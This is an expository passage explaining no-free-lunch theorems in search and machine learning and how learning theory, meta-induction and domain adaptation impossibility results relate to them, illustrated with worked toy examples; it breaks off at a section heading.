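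In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (2001), Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint calculated how common closed sets are. Functions that are rearrangements of each other form a class, and a closed set consists of one or more whole classes. The ovens fall into four classes, with zero, one, two or three good settings, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of ovens are closed. With eight settings, only 511 of more than 10⁷⁷ sets are closed, a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

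This count proves less than it seems to, because it treats every set of functions as equally likely to be the relevant one, the same kind of assumption that makes the original theorem look unrealistic. Igel and Toussaint recognised that the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice, and gave a separate argument that they are not. In most real problems, the function's value cannot jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring points. A set of functions with such a limit on steepness is not closed, because shuffling the values of the function with the widest range can put its highest and lowest values on neighbouring points, which breaks the limit.

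Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, showed that the tie also fails if the functions' descriptions have to be short enough. But the tie still holds for some sets of simple functions. For example, a function that equals 1 at one of a million points and 0 at the rest takes only about 20 bits to specify, and the set of all such functions is closed under permutation.

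In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (2003), Igel and Toussaint also dropped the requirement of equal weights. They showed that, for any distribution over functions, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. For example, if each oven setting independently works with probability 0.9, an oven with three good settings is far more likely than one with none, but every plan still has a 1% chance of failing on its first two tries. A distribution chosen at random has probability zero of meeting this condition.

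### Knowing that algorithms differ without knowing which is better

These results show that algorithms almost always perform differently on a realistic set of problems. But Wolpert replied in 2020 that, as in prediction, knowing that problems are not all equally likely is not enough to choose an algorithm. The 1997 paper had already argued that a problem's structure justifies a choice of algorithm only if somebody knows the structure and bases the choice on it.

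For example, suppose exactly one of the oven's three settings works, and the baker learns that a particular setting never works, but not which one. Whichever setting it is, the set of possible ovens is not closed, so some plans are better than others. But if low, medium and high are equally likely to be the useless setting, all plans again perform equally well. A limit on steepness is more useful because it relates each setting's score to those of its neighbours. If bread scores run from 1 to 3 and neighbouring settings differ by at most one point, a baker who gets a 1 at low knows that medium cannot score 3, and should try high next.

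Even then the advantage may be narrow. The overview *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes the 2002 "almost no free lunch" theorem of Droste, Jansen and Wegener. The theorem states that for each function on which a search method is efficient, one can construct many related functions on which the same method does badly.

### Infinitely many points

Search on a digital computer is always finite, but quantities such as an oven's temperature are easier to think of as continuous. In 2010 Auger and Teytaud concluded that the no-free-lunch theorem has no counterpart for continuous domains. In *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum* (2015), Alabert, Berti and colleagues found a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof. They still accept the result under its stated conditions, and they worked out which of those conditions are responsible for it.

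They treat the objective as a random function on the interval from 0 to 1. All algorithms perform equally well if the function's values at different points are independent draws from one distribution, and also if the function is a random constant. An infinite number of points is therefore not enough to break the tie. Measurability breaks it, a technical condition that random functions must meet before one can sensibly average them over an interval.

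Alabert and colleagues proved that, for measurable functions whose values have finite variance, search algorithms can tie under every performance measure at once only if the values at any two points are equal with probability 1. Such a tie requires the values at every pair of points to have the same correlation, however far apart the points are. Measurability makes the correlation approach 1 as the distance between the points shrinks, so it must be 1 for all pairs. Measurability therefore acts as a structural assumption that values at nearby points are related. Alabert and colleagues left open whether ties occur in more cases when performance is measured only by the lowest value found.

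### Free lunches in self-play

In the 1997 theorem, performance depends only on values the algorithm has obtained. Wolpert and Macready dropped this condition in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) and found problems where some algorithms are better than others even when performance is averaged equally over all functions. Their main case is self-play, where programs play training games against each other to produce a champion, which then meets an unknown antagonist. The champion's score is its worst payoff over every reply the antagonist could make, including replies that never occurred in training.

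Suppose the champion can use strategy 1 or strategy 2, the antagonist has two replies to each, and every pairing pays either ½ or 1. There are 16 possible payoff functions. In two training games, strategy 1 earns ½ against one of the replies and strategy 2 earns 1 against the same reply. Strategy 1's worst payoff must then be ½. Strategy 2's worst payoff depends on the untested reply and is ½ or 1 equally often, for an average of ¾, so strategy 2 is the better one to enter.

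The choice of training games also affects the champion's worst payoff. With ten strategies, ten replies to each, and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an average worst payoff of 0.091 for a champion chosen without training. Ten training games raise this to 0.100 if they try each strategy once, and to 0.123 if they try one strategy against every reply. These figures are averages, so the better method can still do worse on a particular payoff function, although the paper's introduction describes some self-play algorithms as superior for all problems.

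The advantage exists because the final contest can include replies seen in training, so the training results count towards the score. Memorisation has a similar advantage in prediction when risk is calculated over inputs that include the training set. Biological evolution usually has no final contest, and Wolpert and Macready argue that the tie then returns, as long as the same combination of strategies and population sizes never recurs.

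### From search back to prediction

In both search and prediction, the basic reason algorithms tie is that the values at untried points are independent of those already known. *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides from TU Berlin, also gives this reason.

Wolpert has used this similarity to apply techniques from supervised learning to search. Some search methods keep a probability distribution over where to look next, and choosing that distribution from past evaluations is formally the same problem as choosing a rule from a training set. A researcher can therefore use cross-validation on points already evaluated to adjust how randomly the search moves. Wolpert reports that such methods do well in experiments, though good performance isn't guaranteed without an assumption about the objective.

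Other parts of the theory differ between search and prediction. All search algorithms perform equally on average under any measure based on the values obtained, because they make no predictions to be scored. In prediction, whether learners perform equally depends on the loss function. If a set of functions is closed under permutation, all search algorithms perform equally on average over it, but learners may not. Consider all functions on a hundred points that are 1 at one point and 0 elsewhere. Every search algorithm needs 50.5 evaluations on average to find the 1. But after seeing fifty points labelled 0, a learner that predicts 0 for the other fifty makes only one mistake, while one that predicts 1 makes 49. Knowing how common each label is can be enough for accurate prediction, but efficient search also requires some information about where the good values are.

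## How learning theory is consistent with the theorems

Learning theorists prove that some algorithms are better than others. Their standard example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in a hypothesis class that makes the fewest errors on the training set. They can show that it beats the opposite procedure, which picks the rule with the most errors. This seems to conflict with Wolpert's theorem, which implies that the two procedures have the same off-training-set error on average over all target functions.

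### A bad case for every learner

Many textbooks give a no-free-lunch theorem that has no average in its statement. In the version in *Understanding Machine Learning*, there are two labels, and the m training examples number fewer than half of the possible inputs. The theorem then reads:

For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution over inputs and a target function for which the algorithm's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

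Another algorithm could succeed at the same task. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the target function would have zero risk.

The proof uses any 2m inputs, all equally likely, which can be labelled in 2²ᵐ ways. A training set of m examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen, and the algorithm mislabels half of the unseen ones on average over all labellings. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labelling gives it an expected risk of 1/4 or more. If its risk on that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability p, its expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is at least 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the result in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked every step.

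The lower bound on expected risk rises as the number of possible inputs grows relative to the number of examples. With k times as many inputs as examples, some target gives an expected risk of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 0.45 for k = 10.

This proof uses the same count as Wolpert's theorem, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Wolpert's theorem implies that all algorithms perform equally well on average. The textbook theorem implies only that every algorithm fails at some task that another can do, and it would still hold if one algorithm failed on a few targets and another on nearly all. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider this weaker conclusion the sound lesson of the no-free-lunch results, because it needs no assumption about how likely each target is. They also cite Gordon Belot's work on predicting sequences, where for every algorithm, another succeeds wherever the first does and in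 further cases, so some algorithms are strictly better than others but none is best.

### What a hypothesis class changes

The proof assumes that any labelling of the 2m inputs could be the true one. A hypothesis class removes this assumption. Suppose the newcomer to the papaya island knows that a papaya is tasty exactly when its colour falls within some range and its softness within another. Each such rule is a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness.

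Rectangles can label some sets of four papayas in all 16 possible ways, but they cannot label any set of five in all 32. Given five papayas, choose one that is furthest left on the chart, one furthest right, one highest and one lowest. At least one papaya is left over, and any rectangle that contains the chosen ones also contains it, so no rectangle can exclude it alone. The class of rectangles therefore has VC dimension 4, and the textbook proof fails for it when m is 3 or more. A hundred papayas have about 10³⁰ possible labelings, but rectangles can produce at most about 21 million of them, so the labels of the papayas already tasted carry information about the rest.

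Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis discovered in 1970 that this dimension determines which classes a learner can learn. If the VC dimension d is finite, a learner can get within ε of the lowest risk in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. The number of examples it needs lies between

C₁ · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² and C₂ · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for all distributions. The number of adjustable parameters is not what matters. The textbook describes a class of rules built from a sine wave with a single parameter, its frequency, that has infinite VC dimension.

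This guarantee holds even if the target lies outside the class, but it is then only relative to the best rule in the class, which may be poor. The textbook splits a learner's risk into the approximation error, which is the risk of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error, which is how much the learner's risk exceeds that. More data reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error.

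The proof for a finite class uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the chance of a single rule's training error differing from its risk by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one of the |H| rules in the class is at most the sum of their individual chances, so it is at most 2|H| exp(−mε²/2). This bound is no more than δ once m reaches 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². When every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its risk, the rule with the fewest training errors has a risk within ε of the best in the class.

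Both the positive and the negative theorem can apply to the same learner. Suppose colour and softness each take 100 values, giving 10,000 kinds of papaya and about 25.5 million rectangles. By the formula, a sample of about 4,150 papayas is enough for the learner to get within 0.1 of the best rectangle's risk with 95% probability. Since 4,150 is less than half of 10,000, the negative theorem also applies, and for some target the learner's expected risk is at least 0.25. The two results are consistent because no rectangle fits that target well. At most 0.1 of the risk comes from falling short of the best rectangle and at most 0.05 from unlucky samples, so even the best rectangle mislabels at least 10% of the papayas.

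### Limits on the inputs

Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so the textbook theorem applies to any training set of fewer than 550 billion examples. But in practice a few kinds of input may account for almost all cases, so Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, look for a theorem that takes the data distribution into account.

They measure how evenly a distribution Q spreads its probability by its Rényi entropy. For an order α strictly between 0 and 1, this is

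H_α(Q) = ln(Σ Q(z)^α) / (1 − α).

The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of inputs. At order 0 it equals the number of inputs that can occur, and at higher orders rare inputs count for less. Suppose one kind of papaya makes up 99% of the crop and 999 other kinds share the remaining 1% equally. The effective number of kinds is 1,000 at order 0, about 17 at order 1/2 and about 1.1 at order 1.

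In their no-free-lunch theorem, the learner has at most n₀ examples, and the effective number of inputs cannot exceed 2n₀ at any order from 0 to 1. Every algorithm still has a bad case within this limit, with the textbook's constants of 1/8 and 1/7. The proof applies the textbook theorem to 2n₀ equally likely inputs. The result is a modest extension, because the condition at order 0 already limits the number of possible inputs to 2n₀. It also does not imply that every distribution with a large effective number of inputs is hard. For example, a learner that has tasted the common papaya and remembers its label has a risk of at most 1%, even though there are 1,000 kinds.

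Suzuki and Wang give a matching upper bound on the gap between training error and risk. It covers any deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, however large the model. The number of examples sufficient for a small gap grows roughly in proportion to the effective number of inputs. Replacing the true labels with random ones from ten options raises the effective number tenfold. This agrees with a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which neural networks fitted random labels but failed on new examples.

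But the bound is far from practical. One term in the formula alone requires about 800 million examples to keep the gap below 0.1 with 95% probability. Suzuki and Wang also concede that estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as learning itself. A model can also have a small gap but a high risk if it does equally badly on old and new examples.

### What the uniform average assumes

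None of this explains how empirical risk minimisation and its opposite can perform equally well in Wolpert's theorem. Wolpert's explanation was that learning theorists also count errors on inputs already seen, which his theorem excludes. But the two measures of error are nearly equal when inputs rarely repeat, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald looked for another explanation.

For a finite class F and n training examples, the expected risk of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|F| / (2n)). The same proof shows that choosing the rule with the highest training error comes equally close to the worst rule. With 1,000 rules and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.006. Both procedures have an average error of 1/2 under the uniform average over targets, so the best rule's average risk is at least about 0.494 and the worst rule's is at most about 0.506.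 The procedures tie because, averaged over targets, even the best and worst rules in the class are not much better or worse than guessing. This is true of any class of that size, whichever rules it contains.

On this view, the uniform distribution amounts to assuming "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", as Rao and colleagues put it in a passage quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald. Carnap rejected an equivalent assumption in 1950 because anyone who adopted it would never let past experience influence their expectations.

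Part of the puzzle remains without the uniform average. For any two algorithms, there is still some target on which the first has an error of at least 1/2 and the second does better. On some targets, then, picking the rule with the most training errors beats picking the one with the fewest. But the same bounds apply to those targets, so with enough examples, picking the rule with the most errors can win only if every rule in the class performs about as well as guessing, and then only by a tiny margin.

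Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, whoever holds them needs a reason for making them uniform. If they are physical chances, somebody needs to explain what process picks a world at random. Wolpert leans towards physical chances, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he does not explain them well enough to support the claim that all algorithms are equal.

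### Algorithms that take a model as input

Wolpert defines a learning algorithm as a function from a training set to a rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a data-only algorithm and argue that it misdescribes many standard methods. Empirical risk minimisation cannot produce a rule from a training set without a hypothesis class, and a Bayesian learner also needs a prior distribution. The user supplies this second input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model, and it provides the inductive bias for the task.

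Their argument draws on philosophical work about induction. Elliott Sober accused Hume of wrongly moving from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every inductive inference needs". If different inferences rely on different local assumptions, nobody has to defend a general principle that nature is uniform. Similarly, a user of empirical risk minimisation needs a reason to think that the chosen class contains a good rule for the task at hand, but doesn't have to claim that the world favours the method. If the class does contain a good rule, the method will find one nearly as good.

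Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation in the same way, treating the list of candidate algorithms as the model. They analyse a simple version in which the practitioner trains K candidates on half of the n examples and keeps the rule that makes the fewest errors on the other half. The expected risk of the chosen rule is at most √(ln K / n) above that of the best candidate trained on the same half. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most about 0.026. The same bound applies to the difference in expected risk between the rule chosen by anti-cross-validation and the worst candidate.

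One use is to choose k in the k-nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new input by majority vote among the k most similar training examples. With k = 1 the method makes no training errors unless two identical inputs have different labels, so k should be chosen by errors on the held-out half rather than by training errors. The guarantee becomes useless if the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of examples, as can happen when each candidate uses a different subset of the available features.

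Method and model are harder to separate in deep learning. A large neural network can represent almost any continuous function, so limits on what it can represent don't explain its success. Many settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, tends to find some of these rather than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the bias is hard to separate from the algorithm in this case, so their account is least informative about deep learning, the most widely used method.

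### Wolpert's objections to guarantees

Wolpert answers arguments from learning theory in his 2020 chapter. He calls it "backwards" to state guarantees for a fixed target, since practitioners do not know the target. He adds that a guarantee of lower risk for every target does not guarantee lower off-training-set error without a distribution over targets, however many inputs there are.

The objection is correct about any particular training set, as the example of the hundred tasteless foods showed, but it is less convincing as a defence of anti-cross-validation. A bound that holds for every target also holds on average over any distribution of targets, including the uniform one. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the risk from cross-validation is within 0.026 of the best candidate's, and the risk from anti-cross-validation is within 0.026 of the worst candidate's. Cross-validation's expected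 risk can therefore be at most about 0.05 higher than anti-cross-validation's, but it can be almost 1 lower if the candidates range from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong. If inputs rarely repeat, almost the same is true of off-training-set error.

Wolpert thought this kind of lopsided comparison might one day provide a reason to use cross-validation. The averages can still be equal, because on most targets the candidates all perform about as well as guessing and the choice between them hardly matters.

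Wolpert's other objection is that apparent proofs in favour of simple hypotheses hide a prior. Some Bayesians, for example, compare groups of hypotheses, called models, by how probable each group makes the data, and find that simpler groups tend to score higher. Wolpert replies that the grouping is arbitrary, and that with a suitable regrouping the same reasoning would favour any algorithm over any other. He makes a similar reply to universal priors, which give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. This objection stands, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not dispute the general point. Choosing a model means making an assumption that learning theory does not justify. They expect that anyone who tries to justify a model will soon have to appeal to assumptions from outside machine learning, and will then face Hume's original problem.

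### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to go further and answer Hume. He describes Wolpert's theorem as a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism that seems to conflict with his own results, in the abstract of *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016). He proposes applying induction to methods of prediction. A meta-inductive forecaster tracks how well other forecasters have done and bases its predictions on theirs. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* describes this as a refinement of Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can.

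The mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. Its central quantity is regret, the number of errors a forecaster has made minus the number made by the best forecaster on a list. For example, suppose two simple forecasters predict whether each of three breakfasts will be tasty. One always predicts "tasty" and the other always predicts "not tasty". A meta-inductive forecaster copies whichever has made fewer errors so far. When they are tied, it gives each outcome a probability of one half, which counts as half an error. In the table, T is a tasty breakfast and N is one that is not.

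| History | Errors of "always tasty" | Errors of "always not tasty" | Errors of the meta-inductive forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 3 | ½ |
| TTN | 1 | 2 | 1½ |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 1 | 1½ |
| NNN | 3 | 0 | ½ |

All three forecasters average 1½ errors, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. But the meta-inductive forecaster makes at most one more error than the better of the other two, while either of those two can make three more errors than the other.

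Copying the leader outright does not work in the long run. If good and bad breakfasts alternate, the copier makes 1½ errors every two days and the simple forecasters only one, so its regret keeps growing. Better methods combine all the forecasts and gradually shift weight towards the more successful forecasters. With K forecasters and n predictions, one such method keeps its regret below √(n ln K / 2) for every sequence of events. With ten forecasters and a thousand days, it makes at most 34 more errors than the best forecaster. Schurz concludes that meta-induction is justified without any assumption about the world. Since ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far, following meta-induction then means relying on it.

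In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) accepts the mathematics of meta-induction but says it does not conflict with his theorems. The theorems compare the expected performance of algorithms considered separately, and do not restrict how the errors of different algorithms are correlated. Meta-induction uses such correlations, so he counts it as one free lunch among several.

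He also doubts that it justifies what scientists do. The method requires revising the choice of theory after every observation, but scientists don't do this, and they consider only a few theories at a time. A shorter list tightens the bound on regret but is less likely to contain a good theory. If every forecaster on the list does no better than guessing, the meta-inductive forecaster will do at most slightly better than guessing. Like empirical risk minimisation, it is guaranteed to do well only relative to the alternatives it is given.

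Wolpert also claims that Schurz favours a prior under which every number of tasty breakfasts is equally likely, rather than every sequence. Over three days, TTT would then have probability 1/4, and TTN, TNT and NTT would have 1/12 each. After two tasty breakfasts, the chance of a third would be 3/4, so induction works under this prior. Wolpert objects that experiments in statistical physics contradict this prior. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. The regret bound supports his reply because it holds for each sequence separately.

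### The same distribution for training and test

The guarantees for hypothesis classes and for cross-validation assume that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from a single distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that empirical risk minimisation depends on this assumption, and say that theorists can relax it only a little. Regret bounds do not need a common distribution, but they require the forecaster to see the right answer after each prediction. They therefore give no guarantee to someone who trains a rule in one place and uses it in another without further labels.

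Cross-validation on data from one country can choose the worse rule for another, as the invented towns with frosty winter days show. A practitioner has two rules for telling high towns from low ones. One always predicts "low", and the other predicts "high" on a frosty day and "low" otherwise. In the country where one town in ten is high, "always low" has a risk of 10% and the frost rule 13%, so with enough data cross-validation chooses "always low" and anti-cross-validation chooses the frost rule. In the country where half the towns are high, "always low" has a risk of 50% and the frost rule 25%. Anti-cross-validation has therefore made the better choice for the second country, and more data from the first would only make cross-validation more likely to choose the worse rule.

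## Impossibility results for training and test data that differ

Inputs from a new environment are often easy to collect, even when labels are hard to get. For example, a firm with a spam filter trained on its current users' email can see a new user's messages before that user has marked any as spam. In this setting, called domain adaptation, the learner receives labelled examples from a training environment and unlabelled inputs from a test environment, and must return a rule with low risk in the test environment.

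### An upper bound on test risk

Most of the theory builds on a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved first and that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, refined. For every rule h in a hypothesis class,

test risk of h ≤ training risk of h + distance + λ.

Training risk is the rule's risk in the training environment. If the class has finite VC dimension, a large labelled sample is enough to estimate this risk.

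The distance measures how much the inputs differ between the environments. Any two rules in the class disagree on some set of inputs, which may be more common in one environment than in the other. The distance is the largest such difference in frequency over all pairs of rules. It can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, again if the VC dimension is finite. Statisticians more often use a distance that compares the distributions on every possible set of inputs, which cannot be estimated reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

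The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of training risk and test risk that any single rule in the class achieves. It is small only if one rule works well in both environments.

In the example of the two countries with frosty winter days, suppose the class contains only "always low" and the rule that predicts "high" on frosty days. These rules disagree exactly on frosty days, which make up 15% of days in the first country and 35% in the second, so the distance is 20%. The frost rule has risks of 13% and 25%, which add up to a λ of 38%. "Always low" has a training risk of 10%, so the bound on its test risk is 10 + 20 + 38 = 68%. Its actual test risk is 50%. Weather records from both countries are enough to estimate the distance, but λ also depends on the altitudes of towns in the second country.

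The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h\*. In the test environment, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree differs between the environments by at most the distance. In the training environment, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree no more often than the sum of their training risks. Adding the test risk of h\*, the distance and the two training risks gives the bound.

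To estimate the distance, researchers train a classifier to tell which environment an input came from. If it does no better than guessing, the distance is small. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues tried this with a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained the program on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three ways of representing the words. The table shows their distances, converted into the classifier's error rate at separating the two kinds of text.

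| Representation | Training loss | Error in telling the texts apart | Error on biomedical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 5% | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of features | 0.254 | 44% | 56.1% |
| Features chosen to behave alike in both texts | 0.07 | 45% | 21.6% |

The last representation did best because it kept both the training loss and the distance low. The experiment did not measure λ. Ben-David and colleagues admitted that one can construct cases where λ is large even though a good rule for the training environment exists, but they believed such cases do not occur in realistic problems if the hypothesis class is rich enough.

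### Odd and even houses

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that assuming covariate shift is not enough for an algorithm to do without a small distance or a small λ. Many researchers had hoped it would be, since covariate shift guarantees that each input has the same label probabilities in both environments. The paper's main example uses points that alternate along a line, but house numbers work equally well.

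Suppose a street climbs away from a river, and an insurer uses rules of the form "cellars at house numbers below t are damp, and the others are dry". The insurer has inspected the even-numbered houses from 2 to 12 and found all their cellars dry. It wants predictions for the odd-numbered houses from 1 to 11, whose cellars are all damp.

Covariate shift holds, because each house number has one correct label whichever environment it comes from. The distance is also small, because any two of the insurer's rules disagree on a run of consecutive houses, which contains nearly as many odd numbers as even ones. The class contains a perfect rule for each side of the street, but no single rule is good for both.

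| | Six houses on each side | A thousand houses on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk on the even side | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest risk on the odd side | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/1000 |
| Best joint error, λ | 5/6 | 999/1000 |
| Risk on the odd side of a rule that fits the even side | At least 5/6 | At least 999/1000 |

The rule "every cellar is dry" is wrong about every odd-numbered house. The upper bound on its test risk is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1. Its actual test risk is also 1, so the bound is tight in this case.

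The insurer's problem would remain even if the training support included the test inputs, the houses on the odd side that the insurer never looked at. Ben-David and colleagues point out that one can give every missing input a very small probability in the training environment. The supports then coincide, but a sample of realistic size would still almost never contain an odd-numbered house.

Their theorem covers every algorithm, including those that use the unlabelled inputs. However many examples the learner receives, there is a labelling for which its test risk is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, even though covariate shift holds and the distance is arbitrarily small.

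The proof uses only one alternative world, in which the odd-numbered cellars are also dry. The insurer's data are the same in both worlds. Any prediction it makes for an odd-numbered house is wrong in exactly one of them, so the risks of its rule in the two worlds add up to 1. For every possible data set, the risk is therefore at least 1/2 in at least one of the worlds. It follows that in at least one world, the probability of drawing data that lead to a risk of 1/2 or more is at least 1/2.

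The worlds differ in λ, which is 5/6 if the odd side is damp and 0 if it is dry. An insurer who assumes that one rule works on both sides can therefore exclude the damp world. A small λ is thus a structural assumption that the insurer cannot check without inspecting some odd-numbered cellars.

### Why reweighting can hurt

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of its input x in the training and test environments. This gives more weight to inputs that are more common in the test environment. Under covariate shift, if every test input can occur in training, the weighted average of a rule's training errors equals its test risk in expectation. The method can do harm if there are too few examples or the weights are inexact.

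Suppose the street has a hundred houses, and the insurer has inspected 95 of them, numbers 1 to 90 and the even numbers from 92 to 100. Numbers 1 to 70 and the even numbers from 92 to 100 are damp, and numbers 71 to 90 are dry. The insurer needs predictions for the remaining five houses, the odd numbers from 91 to 99.

Without weights, the best rule is "below 71 is damp", which makes five mistakes on the inspected houses, compared with twenty for "all damp". The "below 71" rule predicts that the five new houses are dry. Reweighting cannot match the new houses exactly, because the insurer has inspected none of them, but it can give all the weight to their five even-numbered neighbours. Those neighbours are damp, so the insurer switches to "all damp".

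Reweighting corrects five wrong predictions if the new houses are damp, but makes five correct predictions wrong if they are dry. The insurer cannot tell whether reweighting will help, because the inspections and the list of new addresses are the same in both cases.

This example has the same structure as Ben-David and colleagues' proof that covariate shift and a small λ are also not enough by themselves. Here λ is about 21% if the new houses are damp and 5% if they are dry, and it would be smaller on a longer street with the same top end. The problem is hard because the distance is large, about 96%, since nearly all the inspected houses are elsewhere.

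If the distance and λ are both small, a rule with low training risk is guaranteed to have low test risk, whether or not covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, covariate shift cannot replace either condition and adds nothing once both hold. Aaronson and colleagues keep a version of covariate shift but relax the distance condition for rules that depend on few features.

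### Sample sizes that grow with the number of inputs

These theorems involve test inputs that are rare or absent in the training environment. If every input is instead at least half as likely in training as in testing, a rule's test risk is at most twice its training risk, as Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. If the hypothesis class also contains a perfect rule for the training environment, ordinary learning from training data is enough, and the learner needs no test inputs. The guarantee is much weaker if the lowest training risk is 20%, because the test risk could be as high as 40%.

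Learning is harder when the class contains a perfect rule for the test environment but not for the training environment. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the number of examples needed can then grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This can happen even if covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as likely in training as in testing, and the class has a VC dimension of 1.

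To see why, imagine a club that assigns a million membership numbers at random, half to vegetarians and half to meat-eaters. A caterer has one list with the numbers and diets of randomly chosen members, and another with only the numbers of the guests at a dinner. The guests are either all vegetarians or all meat-eaters, so either the rule "everyone is vegetarian" or the rule "nobody is vegetarian" is correct for every guest. The caterer can tell which rule is correct only if some number appears on both lists. With a hundred numbers on each list, the chance of this is about 1%, and with a thousand it is about 63%. To keep the chance the same in a larger club, the lists have to grow with the square root of the number of members.

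The general theorem has the same square root. For |X| possible inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a test risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the labelled and unlabelled examples together number fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|).

With forty yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 810,000 examples, and every two additional features double the number. In some settings, Ben-David and Urner found algorithms that need only slightly more examples than this. Most of the examples can be unlabelled test inputs, and the number of labelled ones depends only on the VC dimension, in the usual way. Unlabelled data from the new environment therefore provably help, but the total is still far more than a class with VC dimension 1 needs when the training and test distributions are the same.

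Membership numbers are a hard case because neighbouring numbers have unrelated labels. Ben-David also gives a positive result for data where similar inputs usually have the same label, so that the boundaries between labels run through regions with few examples. If the training environment also covers every region that matters in testing, a learner can copy the label of the most similar training example. But when there are many features, the guarantee improves slowly as examples are added. With ten features, halving the part of the bound that depends on sample size takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

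Smoothness assumptions of this kind still give positive results. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) analyses a method that uses a model's predictions as labels for the unlabelled test inputs. In one setting, a shift of size B reduces the effective number of labelled examples from n to about n/B. The method then learns at the best possible rate, even when B is not known in advance, if the target function is smooth and there are enough test inputs.

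### Matching representations across environments

Many researchers have tried to reduce the distance in the upper bound, because they can measure it. They train one neural network to transform the inputs and a second to predict which environment each transformed input came from. The first is trained to make the second's predictions fail while keeping the training labels easy to predict. If this succeeds, the distance between the transformed inputs from different environments is close to zero and the training risk is low.

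The remaining term, λ, can rise at the same time. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Training inputs are spread uniformly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 for inputs above −½. Test inputs are spread uniformly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for inputs below 1½. A rule that assigns 1 only to inputs between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either environment, so λ is zero.

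Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every test input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, which reduces the distance between their distributions to zero. But the label 1 belongs to the upper half in training and to the lower half in testing. Any rule is therefore right about a given number in one environment and wrong in the other, so its two risks add up to 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1. A rule that fits the training labels perfectly gets every test prediction wrong.

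Matching must also fail to some extent whenever labels have different frequencies in the two environments. One town in ten is high in the first country, and half are in the second. If a transformation gives the inputs from both countries the same distribution, any rule based on the transformed inputs predicts "high" for the same fraction q of towns in both. Its risk is at least the difference between q and 10% in the first country, and at least the difference between q and 50% in the second. The two risks therefore add up to at least 40%.

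Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching. It is weaker for perfect matching, giving only about 7% in this example. They acknowledge that it isn't always the tightest possible bound.

They also trained networks of this type on images of handwritten digits and house numbers from three collections with different proportions of each digit. In four tests, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. The decline fits the theory, although the collections differ in many ways besides digit frequencies.

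### Two processes that agree on a window

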